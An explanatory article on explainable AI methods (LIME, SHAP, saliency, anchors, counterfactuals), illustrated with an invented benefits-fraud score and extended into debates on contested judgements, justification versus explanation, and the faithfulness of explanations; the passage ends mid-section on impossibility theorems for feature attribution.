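# Explainable AI for contested judgements in disinformation, medicine and justice

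## What an AI explanation is and how the main methods produce one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of methods for telling people why an AI system produced a particular output or how the system works in general. Social media platforms use AI to flag posts as false, hospitals use it to read scans, and courts in the United States consult risk scores when deciding bail and parole. When people dispute the results, one thing they ask for is an explanation.

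Most of these systems contain a predictive model, which is a calculation that takes facts about a case, called inputs or features, and returns a number, such as a risk score, or a category, such as "spam". In machine learning, developers choose a general form for the calculation, with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training program then adjusts the weights to bring the outputs as close as it can to the recorded answers for many past cases.

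In an invented example, a benefits office scores claimants for risk of fraud. Its model has two yes-or-no inputs: whether the claimant has filed reports late ($A$) and whether the claimant has changed address repeatedly ($B$). The office investigates everyone who scores above 4.

| Late reports ($A$) | Address changes ($B$) | Score $f(A,B)$ | Flag? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | no |
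| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | yes |

Late reports (A) alone add 2 points and address changes (B) alone add 1, but together they add 3 points more than the sum of the two, so the score is $f(A,B) = 2A + B + 3AB$. A claimant with both on file scores 6 and wants to know why.

### From rule traces to black boxes

Early AI systems were easier to explain than today's. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that identified infections and suggested treatments, used rules written by people. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) reproduces one of them: if the organism is gram-negative and has the shape of a coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is Neisseria. MYCIN chained such rules to reach its conclusions, so it could answer a doctor's "why" or "how" by displaying the relevant part of the chain. *Foundations of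 Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) counts this technique among the first computer-based explanations.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso's *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004), which describes a training game for US Army officers. After a mission, the player could click on any computer-controlled soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what its platoon was doing. Van Lent and colleagues based this feature partly on MYCIN. The term spread after DARPA, the US military's research agency, called for proposals in 2016 and opened a programme under the name in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise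 their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because it wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha judged that the old rule traces had fallen short even for the systems that had them, because summarising a program's inner workings does not by itself make them understandable to a user.

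By then machine learning had taken over, and there was often no chain of rules to display. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates two reasons why people cannot read a model. It may be too complicated, or it may be a trade secret. A table like the benefits office's would need over a billion rows to cover thirty yes-or-no inputs. A model's weights are no easier to follow. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network (layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another) to predict law students' grades from three facts, and it had 941 weights. Image models have millions. Rudin's example of a trade secret is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if the company published it.

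One approach is to build an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and otherwise predicts none. An algorithm found these rules by searching for the list with the fewest errors, with a penalty for every extra rule. The other approach, post-hoc explanation, keeps the opaque model and applies a separate method afterwards to explain it. Rudin argues that courts and hospitals should use inherently interpretable models.

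Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A global explanation describes the whole model. For the benefits office, an example would be "we flag people who have both late reports and address changes, and nobody else". *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) describes how developers often give an overview of an opaque model by training a small decision tree or rule set to imitate its outputs. A local explanation covers a single output and is normally what someone disputing a decision wants. The best-known post-hoc methods are local.

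Researchers define explainable AI (XAI) differently. Liao and Varshney use the term for any technical means of making AI understandable, including interpretable models, while *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for post-hoc methods.

### A number for each input

The most common kind of local explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the standard methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME is "model-agnostic" because it needs no access to the model's internal workings and only has to feed in inputs and record the outputs.

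1. Describe the case as a set of parts that a person would recognise, each of them present or absent. For a text these are words, for an image patches of similar pixels, for the claimant the two facts on file.
2. Create many variants of the case by removing parts at random, and run each variant through the model.
3. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results. Its slopes are the explanation.

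In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

In this formula, $x$ is the case, $z$ is a variant of it, and $z'$ describes that variant as a list of parts. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the squared differences between the outputs of the original model and the simple one. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between variant and case grows, following $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$. The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues apply by forbidding explanations with more than $K$ parts. When they tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", the words with the largest slopes included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

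The claimant's case has only four variants, so there is no need to sample. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is

$$g(A,B) = -0.75 + 3.5A + 2.5B .$$

This gives the claimant 5.25, while the model's score is 6. The linear formula is also off by 0.75 on the other three scores, because it cannot represent the 3 extra points that the model adds only when the two facts occur together.

LIME would not normally weight the four variants equally, though. Suppose the claimant's own file has weight 1, a file with one fact removed has weight ½, and the empty file has weight ¼. The slopes rise to 4 and 3, and the fit at her own file improves to about 5.67. As the weighting concentrates further on her own case, the slopes approach 5 and 4, which are the drops in her score without the late reports (from 6 to 1) and without the address changes (from 6 to 2). So the width $\sigma$, which the analyst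 picks, changes the numbers the claimant receives even though the model and her file stay the same.

Saliency maps start from that narrow limit. The inputs of an image model are the brightness values of pixels, and these can change by tiny amounts, so one can compute how fast the score rises or falls as each pixel changes. This rate is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take an image $I_0$ and a category $c$ (say, "dog"), and compute the derivative of the category's score $S_c$ with respect to every pixel:

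$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}| .$$

A single backward pass through the network computes the derivative of the score with respect to each colour channel $k$ of each pixel $(i,j)$. Training uses similar passes to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pass continues back to the pixels. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute derivative across the channels. They display the results as an overlay $M$, which is brightest where a slight change would alter the score most. Other methods produce similar overlays differently, for instance by covering parts of the image and recording how the output changes.

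The benefits office's formula, $2A + B + 3AB$, also works for values between 0 and 1, so it has derivatives. At the claimant's position, where $A = B = 1$, the derivative is $2 + 3B = 5$ with respect to $A$ and $1 + 3A = 4$ with respect to $B$. LIME approaches the same numbers when its weighting is narrow.

They add up to 9, but her score is 6. Removing either fact also removes the 3 points for the combination, so both numbers include those points. Dividing the 6 points between the two facts requires a rule for sharing what they produce jointly. One such rule is the Shapley value, devised in game theory in the 1950s to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the score when inputs are added one at a time, starting from none, across every possible order.

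For the claimant there are two orders. If late reports come first they bring 2 points, and address changes then bring 4. If address changes come first they bring 1, and late reports then bring 5. The averages are $(2+5)/2 = 3.5$ for late reports and $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$ for address changes, which add up to 6 as they should. In effect the rule gives each fact what it earns alone plus half of the joint 3 points. For $M$ inputs the general formula is

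$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, the bracket is what input $i$ adds to a group $S$ that is already in place, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a method for machine learning called SHAP. They considered all explanations that consist of a starting value plus a number for each input, including LIME's, and set three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's actual output for the case. An absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same, regardless of the other inputs, that input's number must not fall. Only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. The evenly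 weighted fit, with its 5.25, fails the first.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP averages the model's output over plausible values of the inputs that have not yet been added. The starting value is then the average output across some population. In the claimant's case, the starting point was a person with neither fact, who scores 0. If the office instead started from its average claimant, and all four kinds of claimant were equally common, the starting value would be 2.25 and the attributions would be 2.125 and 1.625. These attributions explain why she scores higher than average, while the earlier ones explain why she scores higher than someone with neither fact.

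The number of groups also doubles with each added input, so fifteen inputs give 32,768. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values with a weighted linear fit much like LIME's, but with weights that force the fit to be exact when all inputs are absent and when all are present. For the benefits office, this fit must pass through 0 and 6, and its slopes are 3.5 and 2.5. The evenly weighted fit had a different intercept but the same slopes. The slopes match because there are only two inputs, and with three or more they generally differ.

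### Rules and small changes

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) argue in *Anchors* that a defect of linear explanations is that readers cannot tell which other inputs they apply to. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME may show that "not" pushed a sentiment model towards "positive", and a reader may then expect "not" to do the same in sentences where it does the opposite. An anchor avoids this problem because it is an if-then rule that states when it applies. In this example, the rule is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model almost always outputs "positive", whatever the other words are.

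Formally, a rule $R$ that is true of the case $x$ is an anchor if

$$\mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid R)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr] \ge \tau .$$

To test a rule, the method generates random variants $z$ of the case while keeping everything the rule mentions fixed. The rule's precision is the share of these variants in which the output stays the same. It must be at least $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The rule's coverage is how often it applies to random variants when nothing is held fixed, and among rules that are precise enough, those with wider coverage are better. Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the search starts from an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that raises precision most. It estimates precision by sampling and uses most of its samples to compare the candidates hardest to tell apart.

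If the variants for the benefits office are the four kinds of claimant in equal numbers, the empty rule has a precision of ¼, because the office flags one kind in four. Fixing either fact raises the precision to ½, and fixing both raises it to 1, so the anchor for the claimant's flag is "late reports and address changes", with a coverage of ¼. For a claimant with late reports but a stable address, whom the office does not flag, the shorter rule "no address changes" is enough to guarantee a clear result, and it applies to half of all variants.

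A counterfactual explanation turns the matter round and describes what would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues give the case of a loan applicant whom a bank turns down on an income of £30,000 and who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Their general form is: the model returned score $p$ because certain variables had certain values; had those variables had these other values, and everything else stayed the same, it would have returned $p'$. To find the new values they solve

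$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x') .$$

The first term pushes the model's output for the altered case $x'$ towards the desired output $y'$, and the second keeps $x'$ close to the real case $x$. The search adjusts the data while keeping the model's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training. It raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is near enough to the target, and it can start from several random points to find different counterfactuals. For the distance $d$, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies, then adding up the results. This favours counterfactuals that change few variables.

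A careless search for counterfactuals can return impossible values. The law-school data coded race as either 0 or 1, but the first search proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the result closer to the original student. For every black student in their examples, that result included changing race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

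The search is simple in the claimant's case. She would score 1 without the late reports and 2 without the address changes, and either score would clear her. These results have limits as advice for next time, which the literature calls recourse, because she cannot change last year's reports.

Here the anchor shows that the two facts together are sufficient for the flag, and the counterfactuals show that each is necessary.

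### Reasons in words

Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, have made another kind of explanation common, in which the model writes out reasons for its own answer. Afroogh and colleagues call these self-explanations, though "written rationale" is a plainer name. The model produces them without a separate algorithm or formula. Suppose the office drops its score and has a caseworker paste the claimant's file into a language model and ask for a verdict with reasons. The model might reply that she is a high risk because late reports and frequent moves make a household's circumstances hard to verify.

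The model produces this text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the instruction, the file and what the model has already written. If the reasons come first, the verdict therefore depends partly on their wording, but reasons written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. In either order, no step compares the reasons with the calculation that led to the verdict. The invented reply also contains a claim about why late reports and moves should count against anybody, which no attribution or rule could contain.

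In mechanistic interpretability, researchers trace how a network's components, such as neurons and layers, combine to compute an output.

### Several correct answers about one claimant

The claimant now has several answers that seem to disagree. Depending on the answer, late reports contributed 3.5, 2.125 or 5 points. The late reports mattered more than the address changes, yet removing either would have cleared her.

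These explanations are all true of the model, but they answer different questions. Liao and Varshney sort explanations by the question a user has in mind, using a bank of more than fifty questions that they and their collaborators collected by interviewing 20 designers. An attribution answers "why this output?" and a counterfactual answers "what would have to change to get a different one?" An anchor comes close to answering another question on their list, "what could change while the output stayed the same?" The attributions also differ in what they measure. The 3.5 is a share of her score measured from a clean file, the 2.125 is a share of the gap between her score and the average, and the 5 is the effect of removing late reports from her file as it stands.

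Readers can draw false conclusions when they take the answer to one question for the answer to another. If the claimant is told that address changes contributed 2.5 of her 6 points, she may conclude that she would have scored 3.5 with a stable address, when she would have scored 2. This mistake does no harm with the threshold at 4, because both scores are below it. But if the office flagged everyone above 3, she would wrongly believe that it would have flagged her even with a stable address.

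It is still unclear whether she committed fraud, because she would score 6 whether she had hidden a second income or had spent two months in hospital and then moved in with her sister. LIME, SHAP, Anchors and the counterfactual search use only the model and its inputs, which don't include the hospital stay. They also don't test whether late reports and changes of address are a sensible basis for suspicion, or whether 4 points is the right threshold.

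## Contested judgements, and the difference between explaining and justifying

The claimant could accept every number in these explanations and still object to the investigation. If she does, her case is a contested judgement, one that informed people dispute because of the facts, the category, the standard applied or the interests at stake.

A judgement can be hard or high-stakes without being contested. Finding the factors of a very long number can take months of computing, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying. A transfusion of the wrong blood can kill, but doctors agree on what counts as a match and can test for it. Moderators, on the other hand, may argue for an hour over whether a comment under a recipe video is rude, with almost nothing at stake. When a problem is merely hard, an explanation that lays out the working can end an argument because everyone agrees on what would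 count as a mistake, but people may not agree on that when the judgement is contested.

### Four sources of dispute

Sometimes people lack facts that would help them decide. At a bail hearing, for example, nobody knows whether the defendant will commit a crime if released, and nobody can find out later if the judge keeps the defendant in jail.

People can also agree on the facts but disagree about a category. A post might correctly state that most of those who died of a disease last month had received the vaccine, but omit that 95% of the population has received it. If the vaccine cuts the risk of death by 90%, vaccinated people will still account for about two-thirds of the deaths. One fact-checker calls the post misleading because readers will conclude that the vaccine doesn't work. Another uses that word only for posts that contain a false statement, so more data on deaths would not resolve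 their disagreement.

The dispute may also be over the standard, meaning how much risk of error is acceptable. Suppose two teachers agree that using a chatbot in an exam is cheating, and that there is a 60% chance a student did so. One wants to fail the student, and the other thinks the doubt is too great.

Opposed interests alone can keep a dispute going. For example, two patients may need the same donated liver, and a scoring rule puts one ahead. Even if both accept the doctors' forecasts, each has a reason to argue for a rule that favours them.

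The claimant's case could involve all four. She and the office may disagree about whether she hid income, whether an honest late report is a kind of fraud, and whether 4 points is enough to justify an investigation. The office also wants to save money that she needs. A letter from the hospital would help with the facts but not with the threshold.

### The same estimate and opposite decisions

Thresholds deserve a closer look because most predictive models need one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe a decision-maker who cares about a property $Y$ that it cannot observe, such as whether a student cheated. It works instead from features $x$, such as the student's answers, and acts when the probability of $Y$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

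$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathbb{P}(Y=1 \mid X=x) > \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A school that follows this rule will accuse some innocent students unless its evidence is perfect. Philosophers call this inductive risk, the risk of acting on a conclusion that the evidence supports but does not prove. Freiesleben and colleagues, who draw on the philosopher Heather Douglas, hold that choosing how much inductive risk to accept is an ethical decision.

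If 100 students each have an accurately estimated 60% chance of having cheated, about 60 of them cheated and about 40 did not. A school with a threshold of 50% accuses all 100, including the 40 or so who are innocent, while a school with a threshold of 70% accuses nobody and leaves about 60 cheats unpunished. If both schools use the same model, any explanation of how it arrived at 60% is the same at both. A counterfactual explanation does involve the threshold, because it describes a change that would have put the student below it, but it takes the threshold as given.

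What could settle the matter is a view about how bad each mistake is. Write $C_a$ for the cost of accusing an innocent student and $C_m$ for the cost of missing a cheat. If the probability of cheating is $p$, accusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_a$ and doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_m$. Accusing is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_m}.$$

A threshold of 50% implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. A threshold of 70% implies that a false accusation is about 2.3 times as bad as a missed cheat. The old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer gives a threshold of about 91%, if we take it to mean that a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed cheat. Data from past exams can improve the estimate of $p$, but they do not show how much worse one mistake is than the other.

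Freiesleben and colleagues therefore use two notions of a correct decision. A decision is "epistemically correct" if it follows from the true probability and the chosen threshold, and "normatively correct" if it matches what the student did. At the first school, the accusations against the 40 innocent students are epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. A student could still dispute a decision that is correct in either sense by arguing that the threshold is too low or that schools should not punish the use of chatbots at all. Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside and hold decision-makers to their own principles, because they think most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court. This is a sensible way to catch a school that breaks its own rules, but it does not help a student who objects to the rules themselves.

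### Health costs and health needs

The formula also assumes that $Y$ is the right thing to predict. Often developers cannot measure what they care about, so they train the model on something they can measure. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call what developers care about a latent construct and its measurable stand-in a target variable, and warn that the two can diverge.

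The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. It predicted what each patient's care would cost. Sick people tend to need expensive care, but Black patients had poorer access to care, so less money was spent on them than on White patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that among patients with the same risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker and showed more signs of uncontrolled illness. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

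The manufacturer used data on more than 3.5 million patients to confirm the bias, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

A feature attribution for the original algorithm could have accurately listed which facts raised or lowered a patient's predicted cost, but it would not have shown that cost was the wrong thing to predict. The researchers discovered this by comparing the scores with separate evidence of illness. The repair also involved a judgement, because a count of chronic conditions is another proxy for need. Someone who thinks extra help should go to the patients who would benefit most, who may not be the sickest, would want a different target.

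### When the people who label the data disagree

A hospital at least has bills and test results, but for a category such as "misleading", the recorded answers usually come from people the developer pays to label examples. When these people disagree, developers commonly record the majority's answer as the ground truth, the answer that counts as correct in training and testing.

Suppose that 60% of all possible labellers would call the vaccine post misleading and 40% would not. A panel of three, drawn at random, labels it misleading if at least two of them do, which has a probability of

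$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648 .$$

So about 35% of panels would record the opposite answer, and two separate panels would agree only about 54% of the time. On posts like this one, no model can be expected to match the recorded answers more than about 65% of the time, and some of the errors counted against a model depend on who happened to sit on the panel.

A bigger panel makes the label more stable. With 101 labellers, the majority would choose "misleading" about 98% of the time. That would be an improvement if the 40% had misread the post. But if they use a stricter meaning of "misleading", the bigger panel only establishes more reliably which meaning is more common among the people the developer hired. Hiring in another country, or from supporters of another party, might reverse the label. A later explanation of why the model flagged a post would leave out this disagreement,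 because the developer recorded only a single label.

Developers can also keep the split and train a model to predict it. A prediction of 60% is then an estimate of the share of people who would apply the word to the post. There may be nothing more to find out about the post, whereas in the cheating case 60% is the probability that the student cheated, which a confession could settle. A threshold on the predicted share sets how large a majority a platform needs before it acts against a post.

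### Two kinds of "because"

If the claimant asks why the office is investigating her, the office could reply that she scored 6 because she has both late reports and address changes on file. It could also reply that investigating such people is right because they commit fraud far more often than others and the investigation is brief. The first reply explains what caused her score. The second justifies the decision by giving reasons why it is acceptable, and this justification can fail even if the causal explanation is entirely true.

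Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between describing how a decision was made and giving reasons meant to make it acceptable. The English word "because" covers both, so it is easy to present one as the other. In the language model's rationale, for example, an argument for suspecting people who frequently move reads like a description of how the model reached its verdict.

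Kolářová and Schmude apply the distinction to people who want to challenge a decision. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (2026), they argue that these people need to see the rationale as well as the system.

Researchers who agree that justification matters differ over what it has to achieve. Tajouri and colleagues hold that decisions must be justified in the eyes of the people who receive them. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, ask whether an algorithm can help people understand why its decision is correct, and argue that this serves fairness, trust and planning better than openness about its inner workings does. A decision can meet one of these standards and fail the other, since a well-written letter might persuade the claimant to accept a bad decision, and a real fraudster might reject an excellent reason.

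### Binns's argument from public reason

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) looks for a standard that does not depend on either party's approval. The main example is a bank that automatically refuses loans.

1. An organisation is accountable to the people it decides about if it owes them a justification and may face a sanction when they find it inadequate. The bank might have to reprocess the application with a human, for instance.
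2. Every automated decision system rests on assumptions about knowledge and about values. The bank assumes that correlations in past data are good enough grounds for refusing credit, and that it is fair to judge one applicant by how others behaved. A justification has to defend these assumptions.
3. Reasonable people disagree about them.
4. Neither side's standards can simply prevail. If the bank's do, accountability becomes a rubber stamp. If the applicant's do, one person with unusual views can reject even the most accurate and responsible system.
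5. Democracies face the same difficulty with laws, which bind people of different religions and moralities. One answer is public reason, an idea that John Rawls and other philosophers developed. It requires that common rules rest on grounds that all reasonable people can share.
6. On some accounts this requirement applies to anyone with power to make decisions about others, including private companies.

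Binns concludes that an organisation must be able to account for its system by standards of knowledge and value that all reasonable people could accept.

Binns borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund to show what counts as a shared ground. Even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine would still be impermissible. The requirement also limits what people can complain about. If landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, and a rental agency removes that bias from its scoring system, those tenants cannot object to losing their advantage.

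Binns considers the objection that all this is redundant because democratic laws already regulate such systems. Binns replies that legislators cannot foresee how each system will develop, and that a breach of the law may come to light only when an organisation has to spell out its goals and the limits on them. Binns also suggests that if a bank using an opaque model can say only that a neural network produced the result, we may decide that its justification fails by default. But a system's goals sometimes matter more than its mechanism. For example, people may care more about whether a search engine favours popular or authentic results than about exactly how it finds them.

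The weak point is the content of the shared standards, which Binns leaves to reflective equilibrium, a process in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. Binns acknowledges that philosophers disagree about the form this process should take. The requirement works well against the religious landlord but is less help with the two schools. Perhaps all reasonable people accept that a false accusation is worse than a missed cheat, which would exclude thresholds of 50% or lower but still allow both 60% and 80%. Somebody has to choose between them, and public reason could then require, at most, a way of choosing that everyone can accept.

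### The whole model or the single decision

The benefits office could try to meet Binns's requirement by defending its scoring system in general. Philosophers disagree about whether it would still owe the claimant reasons about her own case.

For Huang and Grote, justification concerns the use of a model as a whole, for everyone it might be used on. Part of it is epistemic and concerns whether the model is reliable. Developers usually establish this without looking inside the model, by testing it on cases kept out of its training. The error rate is a good guide to future performance if there are enough test cases and they resemble those the model will be used on. The rest is moral and covers fairness, legitimacy and people's well-being, which an unreliable model will almost certainly fail to respect. Huang and Grote don't expect ordinary people to check any of this. Experts test the model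 and the public is assured that they did so properly, much as with scientific results. The burden of proof lies with the developers and the deployer, whereas a person who contests a single decision has to find the error in it.

Samuel Dishaw takes the opposing view in *The Right to a Justification* (*Political Philosophy*, 2025). As Huang and Grote summarise it, justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision. The claimant's case shows why this is appealing. Even if the office can prove that 60% of the people who score 6 have committed fraud, it may not know whether she is one of them. Grant, Behrends and Basl (*What we owe to decision-subjects*, 2025) also start from what an organisation owes the people it judges, and argue that automated systems sometimes violate duties of consideration towards them.

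People accept some decisions without being given a personal reason. An airport that searches every twentieth passenger can justify the practice without telling any traveller why it picked her. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object to demanding more justification from certain automated decisions than from comparable policies based on social or natural science. They grant that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified individual decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right. The airport example is persuasive partly because the search is short and every passenger is equally likely to be searched. The same argument is much less persuasive when a benefits office stops a family's payments without telling them why.

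Suppose a health system truthfully tells a sick patient that she won't get extra help because her predicted costs are low. Huang and Grote can reject this decision because the target variable does not capture need, a fault that affects the whole population. On Dishaw's view, the decision is unjustified because low future costs are no reason to deny help to someone who is ill. On either view, the explanation's accuracy doesn't justify the decision, although the patient does learn from it what to object to.

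Now suppose the same algorithm turns down a healthy patient. The outcome is right because she doesn't need the help, but using the algorithm is just as unjustified as before. Her good health would be a sound reason to refuse her, but if the algorithm used only costs, her health was not the actual reason. A health system that cites it afterwards is claiming a better basis for the decision than it had. Anyone who asks for the actual reasons behind a single decision therefore needs an accurate account of what the model did, although it is sometimes possible to defend the model as a whole without one.

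The other case is a sound decision that nobody can explain. An opaque model with an excellent record marks a scan as cancerous, and the patient does have cancer. On Huang and Grote's account, the hospital can justify using the model by its record, provided the moral conditions also hold, but Dishaw's requirement is not met until someone can give reasons that concern this patient.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues against systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs, but holds that people can still explain their decisions when an opaque system has only a supporting role. For example, if a model flags a scan and the surgeon operates because a biopsy then shows cancer, the patient gets a reason about her own body even though nobody can explain the model's output. This depends on collecting separate evidence before acting. A judge deciding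 on bail has no comparable test for what a defendant will do next month, and the more the decision rests on an opaque score, the less the judge can justify it with reasons specific to that defendant.

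## Faithfulness: whether an explanation is true of the model

Afroogh and colleagues define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents what the original model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, and an explanation can have either quality without the other. When LIME showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the words "Posting" and "Host", the explanation looked absurd because the classifier was flawed. The language model's explanation that frequent moves make a household hard to verify looks sensible, yet it may have had nothing to do with the verdict. A caseworker can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but needs some way of running the model to judge faithfulness.

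### Changing the input and checking the output

A tester checks an explanation by working out what it implies about the model, changing the input and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Suppose the office tells the claimant only that late reports led to her flag. She would naturally infer that her address changes made no difference. But removing the address changes from her file drops her score from 6 to 2, below the threshold, so the explanation fails on her reading. It would pass if the office meant only that late reports were one of the causes. The tester therefore has to settle what an explanation claims before checking it.

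Write $e(z)$ for the score that an explanation implies for a variant $z$ of the case, and $f(z)$ for the score that the model gives. Over a set $Z$ of variants, the average error is

$$\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} \bigl|f(z) - e(z)\bigr| .$$

When the address changes are removed, the explanation that names only late reports implies a score of 6, which is off by 4. The evenly weighted LIME formula is off by 0.75 on each of the four possible scores, so its average error is 0.75. But it puts every claimant on the correct side of the threshold, so a tester who checked only the flags would find no errors.

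An average can also hide differences between groups. If an explanation matches the model for 95% of long-settled claimants but only 45% of recent immigrants, who make up a tenth of all claimants, it still matches for 90% overall. Methods that imitate a model with one simple formula tend to err this way, because fitting the largest group improves the overall fit most. A deployer can detect this only by testing each group separately.

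An explanation can match a model's outputs on real files and still be false of the model. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record alone. Both are correlated with race in American data, so an explanation that imitates the model could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race. A defendant would then be told that the model predicts an arrest "because you are black". A tester could expose the error by changing only the race on the file, since the model's prediction would stay the same.

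When an input is removed, something has to take its place, and the result can be unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a grey square in it or the file of a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment. The model's output for such a case may mean little. Chen and Storchan (2021), in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, argue that the usual measures put too much weight on these cases, and they find no consensus on how to judge whether an explanation is correct. The "Remove and Retrain" test, which Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) discuss in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and trains the model again without them. This avoids the strange inputs, but the retrained model is not the one that made the decision, and outsiders usually cannot retrain the model.

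### Six methods that disagree

Many analysts compare explanations with one another instead. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal where one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

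The researchers then ran six attribution methods on models for court records, credit applications, news articles and photographs. For the top 11 words in the news articles, rank agreement, the share of top inputs that two methods put in the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a neural network that used court records, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed more on which inputs were in the top five, but the court data had only seven inputs, so any two lists of five share at least three. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

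In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. About a third of their reasons were about the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were about whether the explanation matched intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

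Disagreement alone doesn't prove that any of the explanations is unfaithful, because the methods may measure different things, as they did for the claimant. It becomes a problem when people assume the numbers measure the same thing, as the data scientist with the bankruptcy case did.

### What attributions cannot tell a reader

That data scientist wanted to know which way an input pushes the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods cannot be relied on for this. The theorem covers every method that meets two conditions. First, the numbers it gives the inputs must add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over some comparison population. Second, if the model just adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's number must depend only on that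 input's effect. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a starting case to the real one.

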